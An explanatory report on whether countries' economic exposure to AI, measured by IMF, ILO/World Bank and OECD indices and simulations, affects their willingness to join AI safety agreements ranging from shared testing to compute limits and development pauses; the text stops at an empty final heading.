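# Does economic exposure to AI change a country's willingness to join safety agreements?

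## What economic exposure and safety agreements are

Artificial intelligence (AI) affects national economies very unequally. Firms in a few countries build the most capable models, other countries supply the chips, and others depend partly on office work that the models can increasingly do. AI also carries dangers that cross borders, such as cyberattacks, help with making biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI systems. Governments have discussed these dangers at summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France, and researchers have drafted agreements that range from exchanging test results to halting development. Some governments are much keener on such agreements than others. One explanation is that they expect to gain or lose different amounts of money. Other explanations give more weight to military competition, alliances or the perceived danger.

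### Four kinds of exposure

Economists measure a country's exposure to AI by how much of its work or output consists of tasks that AI can do or speed up. Exposure alone does not show whether the country gains or loses. A lawyer who drafts twice as many contracts with an AI model is highly exposed, and so is a telephone agent whose employer replaces her with one. Economists therefore also measure complementarity, which is how likely AI is to help workers in an exposed job rather than replace them. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has built country indices from both measures.

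A single exposure figure can group workers who may benefit from AI with workers who are more at risk from it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (2025), an IMF working paper, combines labour force survey records with occupation ratings and finds that about a third of workers in the Philippines are highly exposed to AI. Around 60 per cent of those workers have jobs that are also rated as highly complementary to AI. Roughly one Filipino worker in five may therefore become more productive, while about 13 per cent of the workforce are in exposed jobs that are less protected from being replaced.

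In a wider sense, a country is also exposed through the profits its firms make from building AI. These go mostly to producer states, the countries whose firms build the most capable models, which in 2026 are the United States and China. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, nearly twelve times the Chinese total, according to a Stanford estimate quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*. Heavy state spending makes China's effort larger than that ratio suggests. American workers may also be unusually easy to replace, since employers there can change wages and staff numbers quickly. Job losses so far are small. Research at the Dallas Federal Reserve found that employment in the most exposed tenth of sectors fell by 1 per cent after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, while total employment grew by about 2.5 per cent. An American president's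 view of a treaty could still depend on whether he or she focused on technology firms' profits or office workers' jobs.

A country can also gain or lose heavily from AI through trade, even if it doesn't build a leading model. Taiwan makes the vast majority of the world's most advanced chips. Its statistics office expects the economy to grow by 13.28 per cent in 2026, after 8.76 per cent in 2025, as News.at reported in *Taiwans Wirtschaft wächst durch KI-Boom um über 13 Prozent* (2026); export orders in October were 78.3 per cent higher than a year before. The Philippines, by contrast, could lose exports. Outsourcing, chiefly call centres for foreign firms, brought in revenue equal to 8.2 per cent of GDP in 2024 and about 64 per cent of services exports, according to AMRO, a research office that monitors East Asian economies. Those jobs depend on decisions in other countries. If an American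 bank uses a model to answer its customers, the Philippines loses that export whether or not any Filipino firm adopts AI.

So far, that loss is mostly a forecast. *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* (2026), by the industry association IBPAP, counts 1.89 million workers in 2025, compared with AMRO's figure of 1.8 million for 2024. The industry has lowered its growth targets, but its representative told the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, that member firms had found other work for the entry-level staff whose jobs AI had affected.

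Finally, a country can rely on foreign models. Most countries are dependent states, which use leading AI models but do not build them. According to a RAND estimate cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, American models drew 93 per cent of visits to the major American and Chinese chatbot sites in August 2025. Reliance can benefit a country. Singapore has one of the highest rates of AI use in the world, well above the American rate, without bearing the cost of competing to build the best model. But reliance also exposes a country to supply cutoffs and to rules written by other governments. Even France, which has its own developers, announced in early 2026 that government bodies would phase out some Microsoft products and other American platforms for the sake of technological sovereignty.

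### Three grades of agreement

A safety agreement is a commitment between governments to limit dangers from advanced AI. Its compliance cost is what a country gives up by keeping it. This cost varies so much between proposals that a government's "support for AI safety" means little unless we know which agreement it has in mind.

Shared testing and incident reporting are the least demanding commitments. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) is of this kind. Its signatories agree to develop common evaluation methods, publish the non-sensitive findings and warn one another of serious incidents. A government that keeps such a promise has to pay for skilled testers and give up some secrecy, but its companies may still train any model they like.

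Binding limits on dangerous uses or capabilities are more burdensome, because somebody has to obey them. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals and found that most begin with training compute, the number of arithmetical operations used to train a model. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but it correlates with capability, and it requires physical chips from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can hope to detect and count it. Above a set threshold, developers would have to submit their models, information security and internal governance to audit. Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, an international network of AI safety institutes could order a halt to any development whose risks it found unacceptable.

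The level of the threshold determines who bears the burden of an agreement. Proposals in the review set it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The European Union's AI Act already attaches special duties to models above 10²⁵. Some drafts add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory may build models, and some add another above which nobody may. Limits based on capability would address the concern more directly but would be harder to apply. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that present tests cannot certify a system as safe, so a government accepting such a limit could not be sure in advance when it would apply.

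A limit on compute slows development without stopping it, because better data and algorithms keep improving models trained below the limit, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. A pause goes further by stopping or slowing the development of more capable AI for a time, and it is the most expensive kind of agreement. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superintelligence as a probable cause of human extinction. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would reach well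 below the frontier of 2026. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors (worth about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Because better algorithms also make models more capable, the draft restricts research too.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would forgo useful capabilities, give up the American technological lead, risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors, and impose losses on industry and financial markets. People could still use existing AI. Verification is also costly, and its cost may determine how long a pause can last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan in which the United States and China stop frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040, with declared compute, counted chips and audited data centres. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so each year a cheater could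 reach the frozen frontier faster. In the paper's model, if monitoring costs half as much as assumed, cooperation remains supportable for 31.8 months, little more than half of the planned five years. If monitoring costs twice as much as assumed, cooperation is unsupportable from the start.

A government can weigh the compliance cost against its vulnerability, meaning the harm it expects if there is no agreement. Other countries may also offer it a side payment, in money, technology or market access, to join or stay in. Scher and colleagues suggest security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions in reserve. Even when vulnerability and the side payment together exceed the compliance cost, a country may not join, because safety benefits every country, including those that did nothing for it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues,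 describes the result as free-riding, in which each country can hope to benefit from the others' restraint while contributing nothing itself. A calculating government should therefore count only the part of the harm that its own membership would avert. That part is close to zero for a small dependent state and large but uncertain for the United States, since Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

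### How to observe a country's appetite

Governments do not announce how much they would give up for safety, so observers have to infer it from governments' statements, the agreements they sign and what they actually give up.

Leaders' statements are common, but they are weak evidence of a country's willingness to join a safety agreement. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used her State of the Union address to call for slower development of the most advanced models. The speech did not commit any member state to anything. Leaders also speak to voters at home, and can easily drop a theme later.

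A signature is better evidence because it commits a government to a text that others can cite against it. The strength of that evidence depends on the text and on who signs it. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Declaration lacked teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Even when a text is strict, a country with no company near the frontier gives up almost nothing by promising not to train a frontier model. A missing signature is even harder to interpret, because the government may dislike limits, dislike the host, or think the text is too weak to be worth signing.

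The strongest evidence of a country's willingness to join safety agreements is what it has actually given up. The standard here is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their facilities. Finke notes that no voluntary agreement had produced this degree of outside control before. The equivalents in AI would be delaying a model, opening a data centre to foreign inspectors or losing a chip sale. The motive matters too, because a government may accept a loss for reasons other than safety. American controls on chip exports to China reduce American firms' revenue, but they serve rivalry with China at least as much as safety, and a government may accept that kind of loss while refusing any agreement with China.

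### The competing hypotheses

The most familiar hypothesis is that large expected gains make a country resist limits. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario in which leaders recognise a common danger and sign agreements to slow automation, but any country that cheats captures world markets, and the agreements fail. If this is right, producer states and chip exporters should sign agreements that commit them to little and avoid binding ones, and their reluctance should grow with the share of national income that comes from AI. Taiwan's statistics office lists tighter American AI rules among the risks to its forecast, but according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026), these are export controls and local curbs on data centres, not safety treaties. Governments that expect large gains may still join agreements. Finke expects them to care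 more about making sure that the restrictions end when the danger does.

Large expected job losses might instead make a country welcome limits. Scher and colleagues partly rely on this, arguing that a halt would also hold back mass unemployment and so may win support from people who don't fear rogue AI. In an Ipsos survey cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, the countries most pessimistic about AI's effect on their economies were all advanced ones, where more jobs are open to automation. If so, support for limits should be strongest where exposure is high and complementarity is low, and should grow after layoffs. But existing models can already do much of a call centre's work, and even the strictest draft agreement leaves those models in use. A Philippine government worried about its outsourcing industry might reasonably prefer retraining, which AMRO recommends, to a treaty about superintelligence.

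A third view is that a government that relies on AI models built elsewhere has little to lose from limits, but may care most about having a say in them. During the negotiation of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement that all 193 member states adopted in 2024, the developing countries of the G77 joined China in demanding "full and equal participation of all States, especially developing countries", according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If this view is right, dependent states should favour UN bodies over small groups of countries, and ask for access to technology in return for their consent. They might sign many agreements without wanting strict limits.

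Or economics may matter little compared with security and the fear of catastrophe. A government that fears a rival has reason to develop AI as fast as possible so that the rival does not get ahead. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) argues that states remove whatever hinders a technology that adds to national power. If security is decisive, the United States and China would refuse binding limits whatever their job forecasts, and smaller countries would follow their allies. Fear of catastrophe, by contrast, should make governments accept intrusive and expensive agreements. Finke traces the nuclear inspections to this fear; President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would have led to nuclear war at one in three or more. If fear is decisive, an alarming incident should move governments with quite different economies toward agreements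 at about the same time. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an international survey, finds that people who see AI as riskier more often put safety before innovation.

In practice the economic and security motives are hard to tell apart. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a submission in which OpenAI told the American government that state-level rules could harm both economic competitiveness and national security. Some Taiwanese policymakers believe the chip industry protects the island from Chinese attack, so an agreement that cut chip orders would threaten its safety as well as its income. The motives are easier to separate in the Netherlands. Its largest company, ASML, is the only maker of the lithography machines that advanced chips require, but the country is not competing to build the leading model. If expected gains were enough to make a government resist, the Dutch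 should be wary of limits. They signed the Paris Declaration, but it would not reduce ASML's orders, and only a binding limit or a pause would test the hypothesis.

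## Indices of how exposed and how prepared each country is

Researchers need to know which countries can expect gains or job losses from AI before they can test whether those expectations shape a government's attitude to safety agreements. The IMF has estimated exposure to AI for 142 countries and preparedness for 174. Newer studies, including one based on what people ask an AI model to do, give different results for some countries.

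### How the IMF measures exposure

The IMF starts from occupation scores that Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021. They estimated how closely 10 applications of AI overlap with 52 human abilities. They then used O*NET, a US database of what jobs involve, to weight each ability by its importance to an occupation and the level of complexity the work demands. An occupation scores high if it depends on abilities that AI also has, whether AI would help or replace the worker.

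Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024), in *Gen-AI*, turned these scores into country figures. They classed every occupation above the median score as highly exposed, and defined a country's exposure as the share of its workers in those occupations. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, write out the formula for a single sector of an economy. For a whole country it becomes:

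Exposure = Σ (workers in occupation *o* × *H*ₒ) ÷ Σ (workers in occupation *o*)

Here *H*ₒ is 1 if the occupation's score is above the median and 0 if it is not. Suppose there are only four occupations and two countries, with these invented figures:

| Occupation | Score | Workers in country A | Workers in country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and professionals | 0.80 | 30% | 10% |
| Clerks | 0.75 | 20% | 10% |
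| Craft workers and machine operators | 0.35 | 35% | 30% |
| Farm workers | 0.20 | 15% | 50% |

Managers, professionals and clerks score above the median of 0.55, so they count as highly exposed. Exposure is 50 per cent in country A and 20 per cent in country B. The whole difference comes from the mix of jobs, because the method gives each occupation the same score in every country.

If better models added 0.1 to every score, the median would also rise by 0.1, the same occupations would stay above it, and neither country's exposure would change. The IMF's percentages can rise as AI improves only if the order of the occupations changes, so they are useful for comparing countries but don't show how many jobs AI can do.

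### Help or replacement

Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, built the IMF's complementarity score. It reflects the skills an occupation requires and the conditions of the work, such as how serious a mistake would be. A judge scores higher than a clerk, for example, because few societies would accept a ruling from an unsupervised machine. If θ is an occupation's complementarity and θ_min is the lowest complementarity of any occupation, then:

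Adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − θ_min))

In the invented example, suppose clerks have the lowest complementarity, 0.4, and managers and professionals have 0.7. The clerks' score stays at 0.75, but the score for managers and professionals falls from 0.80 to 0.56. Clerks now look more vulnerable, as they do in the IMF's data.

For its country figures, the IMF uses a simpler rule, splitting highly exposed jobs into those with complementarity above and below the median. Cazzaniga and colleagues report these average shares of employment:

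| | Advanced economies | Emerging economies | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly exposed | 60% | 40% | 26% |
| of which high complementarity | 27% | 16% | 8% |
| of which low complementarity | 33% | 24% | 18% |

Cerutti and colleagues, citing the same research, put total exposure in emerging economies at 42 per cent. Exposure ranges from about 46 to 77 per cent among advanced economies, and the most exposed emerging economies, at about 54 per cent, are above the least exposed advanced ones. Using more detailed occupation data, Cazzaniga and colleagues found that almost 70 per cent of British workers and about 60 per cent of American workers are highly exposed, against 41 per cent in Brazil and 26 per cent in India, where most people are farmers, craft workers or labourers.

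Cerutti and colleagues compare the exposure of Chinese and American workers by sector. In finance, telecommunications, computing and other industries that AI affects most, 58 per cent of Chinese workers are highly exposed, compared with 85 per cent of Americans. The figures are 43 and 67 per cent in construction and most services, and 30 and 43 per cent in farming, mining and most manufacturing. Manufacturing makes up a larger share of China's economy, which lowers its overall exposure further.

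Rich countries have more workers whom AI may help than poor countries do, and more whom it may replace, but the ratio of the first group to the second is somewhat higher in rich countries. Among workers in highly exposed jobs, an average advanced economy has about 82 in jobs with high complementarity for every 100 in jobs with low complementarity, while a low-income country has about 44. If governments weighed only the likely winners and losers among their workers, rich ones would have more reason to let AI development continue.

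### The AI Preparedness Index

A country with many lawyers and doctors will gain little from AI if they lack computers, training or reliable connections. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index (AIPI) therefore scores countries from 0 to 1 on four things:

- digital infrastructure
- human capital and labour market policies, including digital skills, retraining and social protection
- innovation and economic integration, including research, trade and foreign investment
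- regulation and ethics, meaning laws that can adapt to digital business and a government able to enforce them

Each of the four parts of the IMF's index combines several indicators from bodies such as the World Bank and the International Telecommunication Union. The IMF rescales every indicator so that the worst country gets 0 and the best gets 1, averages the indicators within each part, and then averages the four parts. Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can hide a serious weakness in one area, but a statistical method that sets the weights from the data gave almost identical results.

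When the IMF put the index online in mid-2024, Singapore scored 0.80, Denmark 0.78 and the United States 0.77, according to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster. China scored 0.63 and ranked 31st of 174 economies, and India scored 0.49 and ranked 72nd. These scores are now more than two years old.

China's rank may seem odd for one of the world's two producer states because the IMF set out to measure readiness to adopt AI "rather than invention leadership". It chose this measure so that it could compare poor countries with rich ones. A country can score well without a company near the frontier, as Denmark does. The AIPI may help to predict which countries will benefit from using AI, but it can't identify those with a leading AI industry to protect.

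The fourth part of the AIPI, its regulation score, also makes the index harder to use in studying safety agreements. If well-prepared countries sign more agreements, part of the reason might be that countries with capable regulators both score higher on the index and are more comfortable with rules. A researcher would need to remove the regulation score before drawing conclusions about economic interest.

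### Differences in tasks and internet access

*Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a joint study for the World Bank and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, offers a newer measure. It covers 135 countries with about two-thirds of the world's workers, but not China. The scores draw on nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's national list of occupations, a survey of 1,640 workers, expert checks and AI modelling. A job is at risk of automation if AI can do nearly all its tasks. If AI can do only some of them, the worker is more likely to keep the job and use AI for part of it.

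By this measure, about 32 per cent of jobs are exposed in high-income countries and 15 per cent in low-income ones. The figure for the United States is 30 per cent or slightly more, half the IMF's figure. The gap shows how much the level depends on where researchers draw the line between exposed and unexposed jobs. But in both studies, exposure is roughly twice as high in rich countries as in poor ones.

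The IMF and a newer ILO and World Bank study disagree about what kind of exposure makes rich countries different. In the IMF's figures, the gap between rich and poor countries is widest for jobs that AI is likely to help, which make up 27 per cent of jobs in rich countries and 8 per cent in poor ones. In the ILO and World Bank study, Gmyrek and colleagues find that such jobs are spread fairly evenly across countries, and that rich countries stand out for jobs at risk of automation. One likely reason is that the two groups of researchers count different workers as likely to benefit. The IMF's high-complementarity jobs are mainly responsible professional posts, such as surgeon or judge, while Gmyrek and colleagues also expect AI to help shop assistants and drivers, who are common in poor countries. The disagreement matters for the hypotheses about safety agreements because rich countries have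 most to gain at work on the IMF's figures, but mainly have more to lose on the newer ones.

Internet access changes the comparison again. In Mali, 12 per cent of jobs are exposed, but only a tenth of the people in them are online, so about 1 per cent of the workforce could use AI in an exposed job. A lack of internet access does little to protect the jobs most at risk, because office workers are usually online. In low-income countries, 72 per cent of graduates whose jobs face automation have internet access. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that poor countries may lose some of their best jobs before they see much benefit.

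The same job title can also mean different work in different countries. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Labor Market Shock*, Paul, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) calculated exposure for 133 countries with two sets of occupation scores, the one from 2021 and another built for language models. The results correlated at 0.99, so the choice of scores hardly affects how countries rank. But both versions assume that an accountant in Ghana does the same tasks as one in Japan, so their close agreement would not reveal an error in that assumption.

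The IMF's method leaves out differences within occupations, but skills surveys suggest that people in the same occupation do different work in richer and poorer countries. Gmyrek and colleagues used surveys from 46 countries and found that workers in poorer countries do less analysis and use computers less, even in highly exposed occupations. After they corrected for this, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell in the exposure ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose. *Workers' exposure to AI across development stages* (2025) similarly finds that workers in low-income countries are less exposed than those in high-income countries, by about 0.8 of the standard deviation among American workers. Most of that gap comes from differences within occupations.

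### Evidence from actual use

All these indices estimate what AI could do. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an IMF working paper by Fan and Nguyen (July 2026), looked at what people used it for. It drew on five samples published by the AI company Anthropic, each of about a million conversations with its model Claude, from January 2025 to February 2026. Anthropic matched each conversation to a work task and used Claude to estimate how long the task would take with and without AI. Changing existing software, for example, takes an estimated 3.54 hours without AI and 18 minutes with it. Fan and Nguyen valued the saved hours at local wages and scaled the total up to all AI services.

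AI saves time worth an estimated $2.7 trillion a year in 86 countries, or 3.4 per cent of their combined GDP. The total could be between $1.6 trillion and $6.1 trillion under other assumptions about Claude's share of the market. The savings equal 4.2 per cent of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6 per cent in middle-income countries and 0.1 per cent in low-income ones. Rich countries are a little over twice as exposed as poor ones by the IMF's measure, but the value of the time they save is around forty times larger relative to GDP.

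That ratio may be too high, because Fan and Nguyen had to assume that people in each country use other chatbots much as they use Claude. If workers in poor countries prefer cheaper rivals, the study undercounts their gains. Claude's own estimates of the time it saves may also be inaccurate. Even so, the gap is so large that exposure alone seems a poor guide to who is benefiting now.

Fan and Nguyen also measured how concentrated the benefits are in well-paid occupations. Their index is 0 if every occupation gains in proportion to its number of workers, and approaches 1 if all the gains go to the best-paid occupations. It is 0.49 in the United States, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania. Nearly all the time saved in India goes to managers and professionals, who make up less than a tenth of the workforce. India's exposure figure of 26 per cent therefore overstates how many Indians currently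 have a direct stake in AI at work. That may change quickly, because the benefits became less concentrated in nearly half the countries between November 2025 and February 2026.

Countries that scored well on the regulation part of the AIPI gained more from AI relative to GDP, even after Fan and Nguyen controlled for income. Many of the countries that benefit most from AI already have strong regulators, which gives some reason to doubt that countries that profit from AI will be hostile to rules. The correlation doesn't prove that good regulation causes the gains.

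### What the indices leave out

Most of these figures rest on judgements about older AI systems. The scores behind the IMF's exposure index date from 2021, before ChatGPT. Paul and colleagues found that they match scores designed for language models almost perfectly, which suggests that the country rankings still hold. Complementarity is more likely to have changed, because it depends on what people will allow a machine to do unsupervised. Cazzaniga and colleagues expect that to shift as AI becomes more accurate, and suggest that patients in countries with few doctors may accept medical advice from AI sooner than patients elsewhere.

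The indices also omit the profits from building AI, and this gap matters more to the question of who signs safety agreements. They measure where people work and how ready a country is to use the technology. Taiwan's chip exports and the revenue of American AI companies come from a small number of workers, so they barely affect an exposure score, but a limit on training or a pause would threaten these incomes most directly. A dependent state such as the United Kingdom can be more exposed than the United States and still have much less to lose from such a limit.

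The IMF's exposure figures also leave out trade between countries, so a Filipino call centre agent with foreign clients counts the same as a clerk in a local bank. Some exported work has already declined. Gmyrek and colleagues cite research on a large online marketplace where companies, mostly in rich countries, hire workers in poorer ones. The number of outsourced service jobs there fell by 39 per cent on average after ChatGPT appeared.

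The indices also don't reliably show whether exposure to AI will bring gains or losses. Workers in jobs with high complementarity can still lose out if they lack the skills to use AI, or if they become so productive that employers need fewer of them. Paul and colleagues found no effect on national unemployment after 2022 that they could distinguish from zero, though three years of data may be too few to detect one. Still, a government that looked only at its unemployment rate would have had little reason so far to seek limits on AI to protect jobs.

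Exposure and preparedness both rise with national income, and the link becomes stronger when researchers correct for the tasks people actually do. Rich countries also tend to have more capable regulators, and many are American allies. If highly exposed countries did sign more safety agreements, the reason could be their income, preparedness, regulators or alliances rather than their exposure. Comparing countries with similar incomes but different economic stakes would help, but China, the most important case, is hard to study this way because it is missing from both the ILO and World Bank study and the usage data.

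## Economic models of which countries gain from AI

Economists estimate how much richer AI will make each country by adding AI to computer simulations of the world economy. Exposure and preparedness scores do not show this, because income also depends on investment, prices and trade. The IMF published one simulation in April 2025, and economists at Harvard's Growth Lab and the OECD published another in March 2026. In both, rich countries gain most, and the United States is at or near the top. But almost all of these gains come from using AI, whereas the stricter safety proposals would mainly limit how developers build it.

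### The IMF's simulation

Cerutti and colleagues start from total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces with a given amount of labour and capital. They assume that AI raises it by a certain percentage in a benchmark country, and then scale that gain up or down for every other region:

Gain in region *i* = benchmark gain × (*P*ᵢ × *E*ᵢ) ÷ (*P*_b × *E*_b) × *A*ᵢ

Here *P* is preparedness (from the AIPI), *E* is exposure, and *b* marks the benchmark country. *A* is access to chips, data centres and AI technology, where 1 means unrestricted access. A second equation divides each region's gain among three sectors in proportion to their exposure. The region's overall exposure then cancels out, so comparing one sector across two regions requires only the preparedness scores and that sector's exposure.

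Take the non-tradable sector, which includes schools, hospitals, shops and building firms. With unrestricted access, the IMF's figures give:

| | Preparedness | Exposure of the sector | Product | Gain relative to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.516 | 1.00 |
| China | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.275 | 0.53 |
| Low-income countries | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.165 | 0.32 |

If AI made American schools and hospitals 5 per cent more productive, those in low-income countries would become about 1.6 per cent more productive. Low-income countries fall behind mainly on preparedness, where they score less than half as high as the United States. China is nearly as well prepared as the United States and falls behind mainly because a smaller share of its workers have jobs exposed to AI.

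The size of the benchmark gain is much less certain. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to take over only 4.6 per cent of tasks profitably within ten years, and to raise American productivity by about 0.7 per cent. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel think that AI could be profitable in half of the 60 per cent of tasks exposed to it, and their median estimate is 6.8 per cent. Cerutti and colleagues therefore ran the simulation twice, with American productivity rising by 4.3 per cent over ten years in the high case and 1.5 per cent in the low one. Output generally rises by more than productivity, because firms also invest more:

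| Increase in output after ten years | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies, such as Japan and the United Kingdom | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, and Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
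| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 0.7% |

The paper's introduction gives slightly higher figures for the United States, 5.6 and 1.9 per cent. Either way, the United States gains about twice as much as low-income countries, with China in between. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that they may underestimate China's gains. They measure exposure by what workers do, so they miss any gains from AI that makes factory robots more capable.

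The gap widens if poorer countries can't get the technology. Cerutti and colleagues also tested a case in which export restrictions and similar barriers halved access, from 1 to 0.5, in low-income countries and every emerging economy except China. Output in those countries rose by about one percentage point less over the decade, and the American gain became more than three times that of low-income countries. Advanced economies and China were hardly affected.

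That percentage point is a rough guide to what access to AI might be worth as a side payment. Countries with no frontier developer would give up little by promising not to train frontier models, so a guarantee of access worth 1 per cent of GDP could easily outweigh the loss. The offer would be worth less to a country that expected to get the technology anyway, perhaps from openly published Chinese models. Better preparation at home would also narrow the gap with rich countries, but a large gap remained when Cerutti and colleagues raised each emerging or low-income country to the level of the best prepared in its group.

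### The OECD and Harvard simulation

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, simulate 76 economies, each with 45 industries, and follow the goods and services that they sell to one another. They calculate an industry's productivity gain over ten years as follows:

Productivity gain = gain per task × share of tasks exposed × rise in adoption

The model uses a gain of 30 per cent per task, based on experiments with workers in areas such as coding and customer service. In finance, AI could speed up about 48 per cent of tasks by the narrower measure. If the share of firms using AI intensively rose by 40 percentage points, productivity in finance would rise by 0.30 × 0.48 × 0.40, or about 5.8 per cent.

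Adoption varies far more between countries than exposure does. Filippucci and colleagues estimate that only about 4 per cent of firms in the average OECD country use AI intensively in their core business. The share ranges from 0.2 per cent in Mexico to 7 per cent in Ireland. In their central scenario, AI spreads at the pace of computers and the internet, slowly at first and then quickly. Countries that start early reach the fast phase sooner, so the gap grows during the decade. They project that by 2034, 30 to 60 per cent of firms in the leading countries will use AI intensively, depending on how fast it spreads, compared with 2 to 10 per cent in Mexico and Colombia.

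In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of real income per person in OECD countries. After ten years, real income per person would be about 1 per cent higher than without AI in countries at the bottom of that range, and nearly 10 per cent higher in those at the top. Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States are near the top because finance and other knowledge-intensive services make up a large share of their economies. Israel, South Korea, Ireland and Sweden also do well, mainly because their firms are quick to adopt AI. Mexico and Colombia are at the bottom. Among the large economies outside the OECD, Indonesia and South Africa gain least.

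Slow adoption limits a country's gains from AI more than its mix of industries does. If every country adopted AI as fast as the United States, even the country that benefits least would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to its labour productivity growth, compared with about 0.1 at its own pace.

The results for China and India depend on which adoption figures are used. Filippucci and colleagues' statistical method, which predicts adoption from skills, infrastructure and innovation, estimates that 0.04 per cent of Indian firms use AI intensively. Several international surveys suggest that adoption in both countries is about 50 per cent higher than in the United States, which would mean about 9.3 per cent. With the survey-based figure, China and India gain between 0.4 and 1 percentage point a year across the scenarios, about as much as the richest countries. The IMF puts China, one of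 the two producer states, in the middle of the ranking, while the OECD and Harvard simulation may put it near the top. A forecast of Chinese policy that relied on either estimate alone would be weak.

Trade spreads the gains across borders in three ways:

- **Imports.** When AI makes foreign banks or software firms more productive, their prices fall and their customers abroad benefit. In the OECD's Latin American and central and eastern European members, cheaper imports can account for half of the total gain.
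- **Exports.** Firms in a country that adopts AI quickly can undercut foreign competitors. Firms in a slower country lose customers to them.
- **Knowledge.** Firms can learn to use AI from foreign suppliers that already do. Filippucci and colleagues first assumed that this knowledge spreads about as easily as the ideas in patents, and found a small effect. When they made the effect about six times stronger, Mexico's gain tripled, because Mexico trades so heavily with the United States. Even then, the ranking of countries hardly changed.

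### A country that does without AI

Filippucci and colleagues also tested what happens if one country does not adopt AI while all the others do, taking each country in turn. The country without AI still benefits from cheaper imports. But its firms face more productive competitors at home and abroad, and for most countries the lost sales almost cancel out the savings on imports. Income in the median OECD country grows only about 0.03 percentage points a year faster, which adds about 0.3 per cent over the decade.

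The lost sales are largest in countries that specialise in the services that AI improves most. They reduce growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year in the United Kingdom, because of its large finance industry, and in Israel, because of its IT services. That is about a quarter of what these countries gain when they do adopt AI. Norway, Australia and Saudi Arabia also lose heavily, because buyers of oil and minerals can easily switch to a cheaper supplier.

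A country that gave up AI on its own would therefore forgo nearly all the benefit. The simulation gives such a country little reason to insist that others give up AI too. The median country gains 0.03 points a year if it abstains alone and would gain zero if no country adopted AI, so its income would be about the same whether or not others joined it. Most of the loss is productivity that its own firms never achieve, and very little comes from foreign competition. A government that refuses to act until its rivals do must then be worried about something else, such as its relative position, its security or the profits of its AI companies.

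### Why a pause would cost less

If a country paused frontier AI development, its banks and hospitals could still adopt existing models. In the OECD and Harvard simulation, that kind of adoption produces the whole gain. Filippucci and colleagues assessed which tasks the language models of 2023 could speed up, together with extra software built around them. On their assumptions, pausing frontier training would not reduce the gain projected in the central scenario.

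A pause could still have costs that the simulation doesn't capture. Firms may be waiting for better or cheaper models before they adopt AI, in which case a pause would slow its spread. In the slow scenario, which also assumes that AI can help with fewer tasks, OECD countries gain only 0.03 to 0.4 percentage points a year.

If a pause moved the whole world from the IMF's high case to its low case, output after ten years would be 3.6 percentage points lower in the United States, 2.3 points lower in China and 1.8 points lower in low-income countries. This comparison exaggerates the loss in one respect, because the low case assumes that firms are slow to adopt AI, which a pause would not require. But it suggests that the United States would lose the most from using AI less productively, even before counting the profits of its AI companies.

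A country that paused alone would also have to decide whether to let its firms use newer models from abroad. If it let them, its own developers would lose business, but the country would keep most of the gains from using AI. If it barred them, its firms would fall further behind with each new generation of models, and the country would gradually come to resemble one without AI. A dependent state has no frontier training to stop, so its economic interest is in keeping access to other countries' models.

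### Emerging economies that export services

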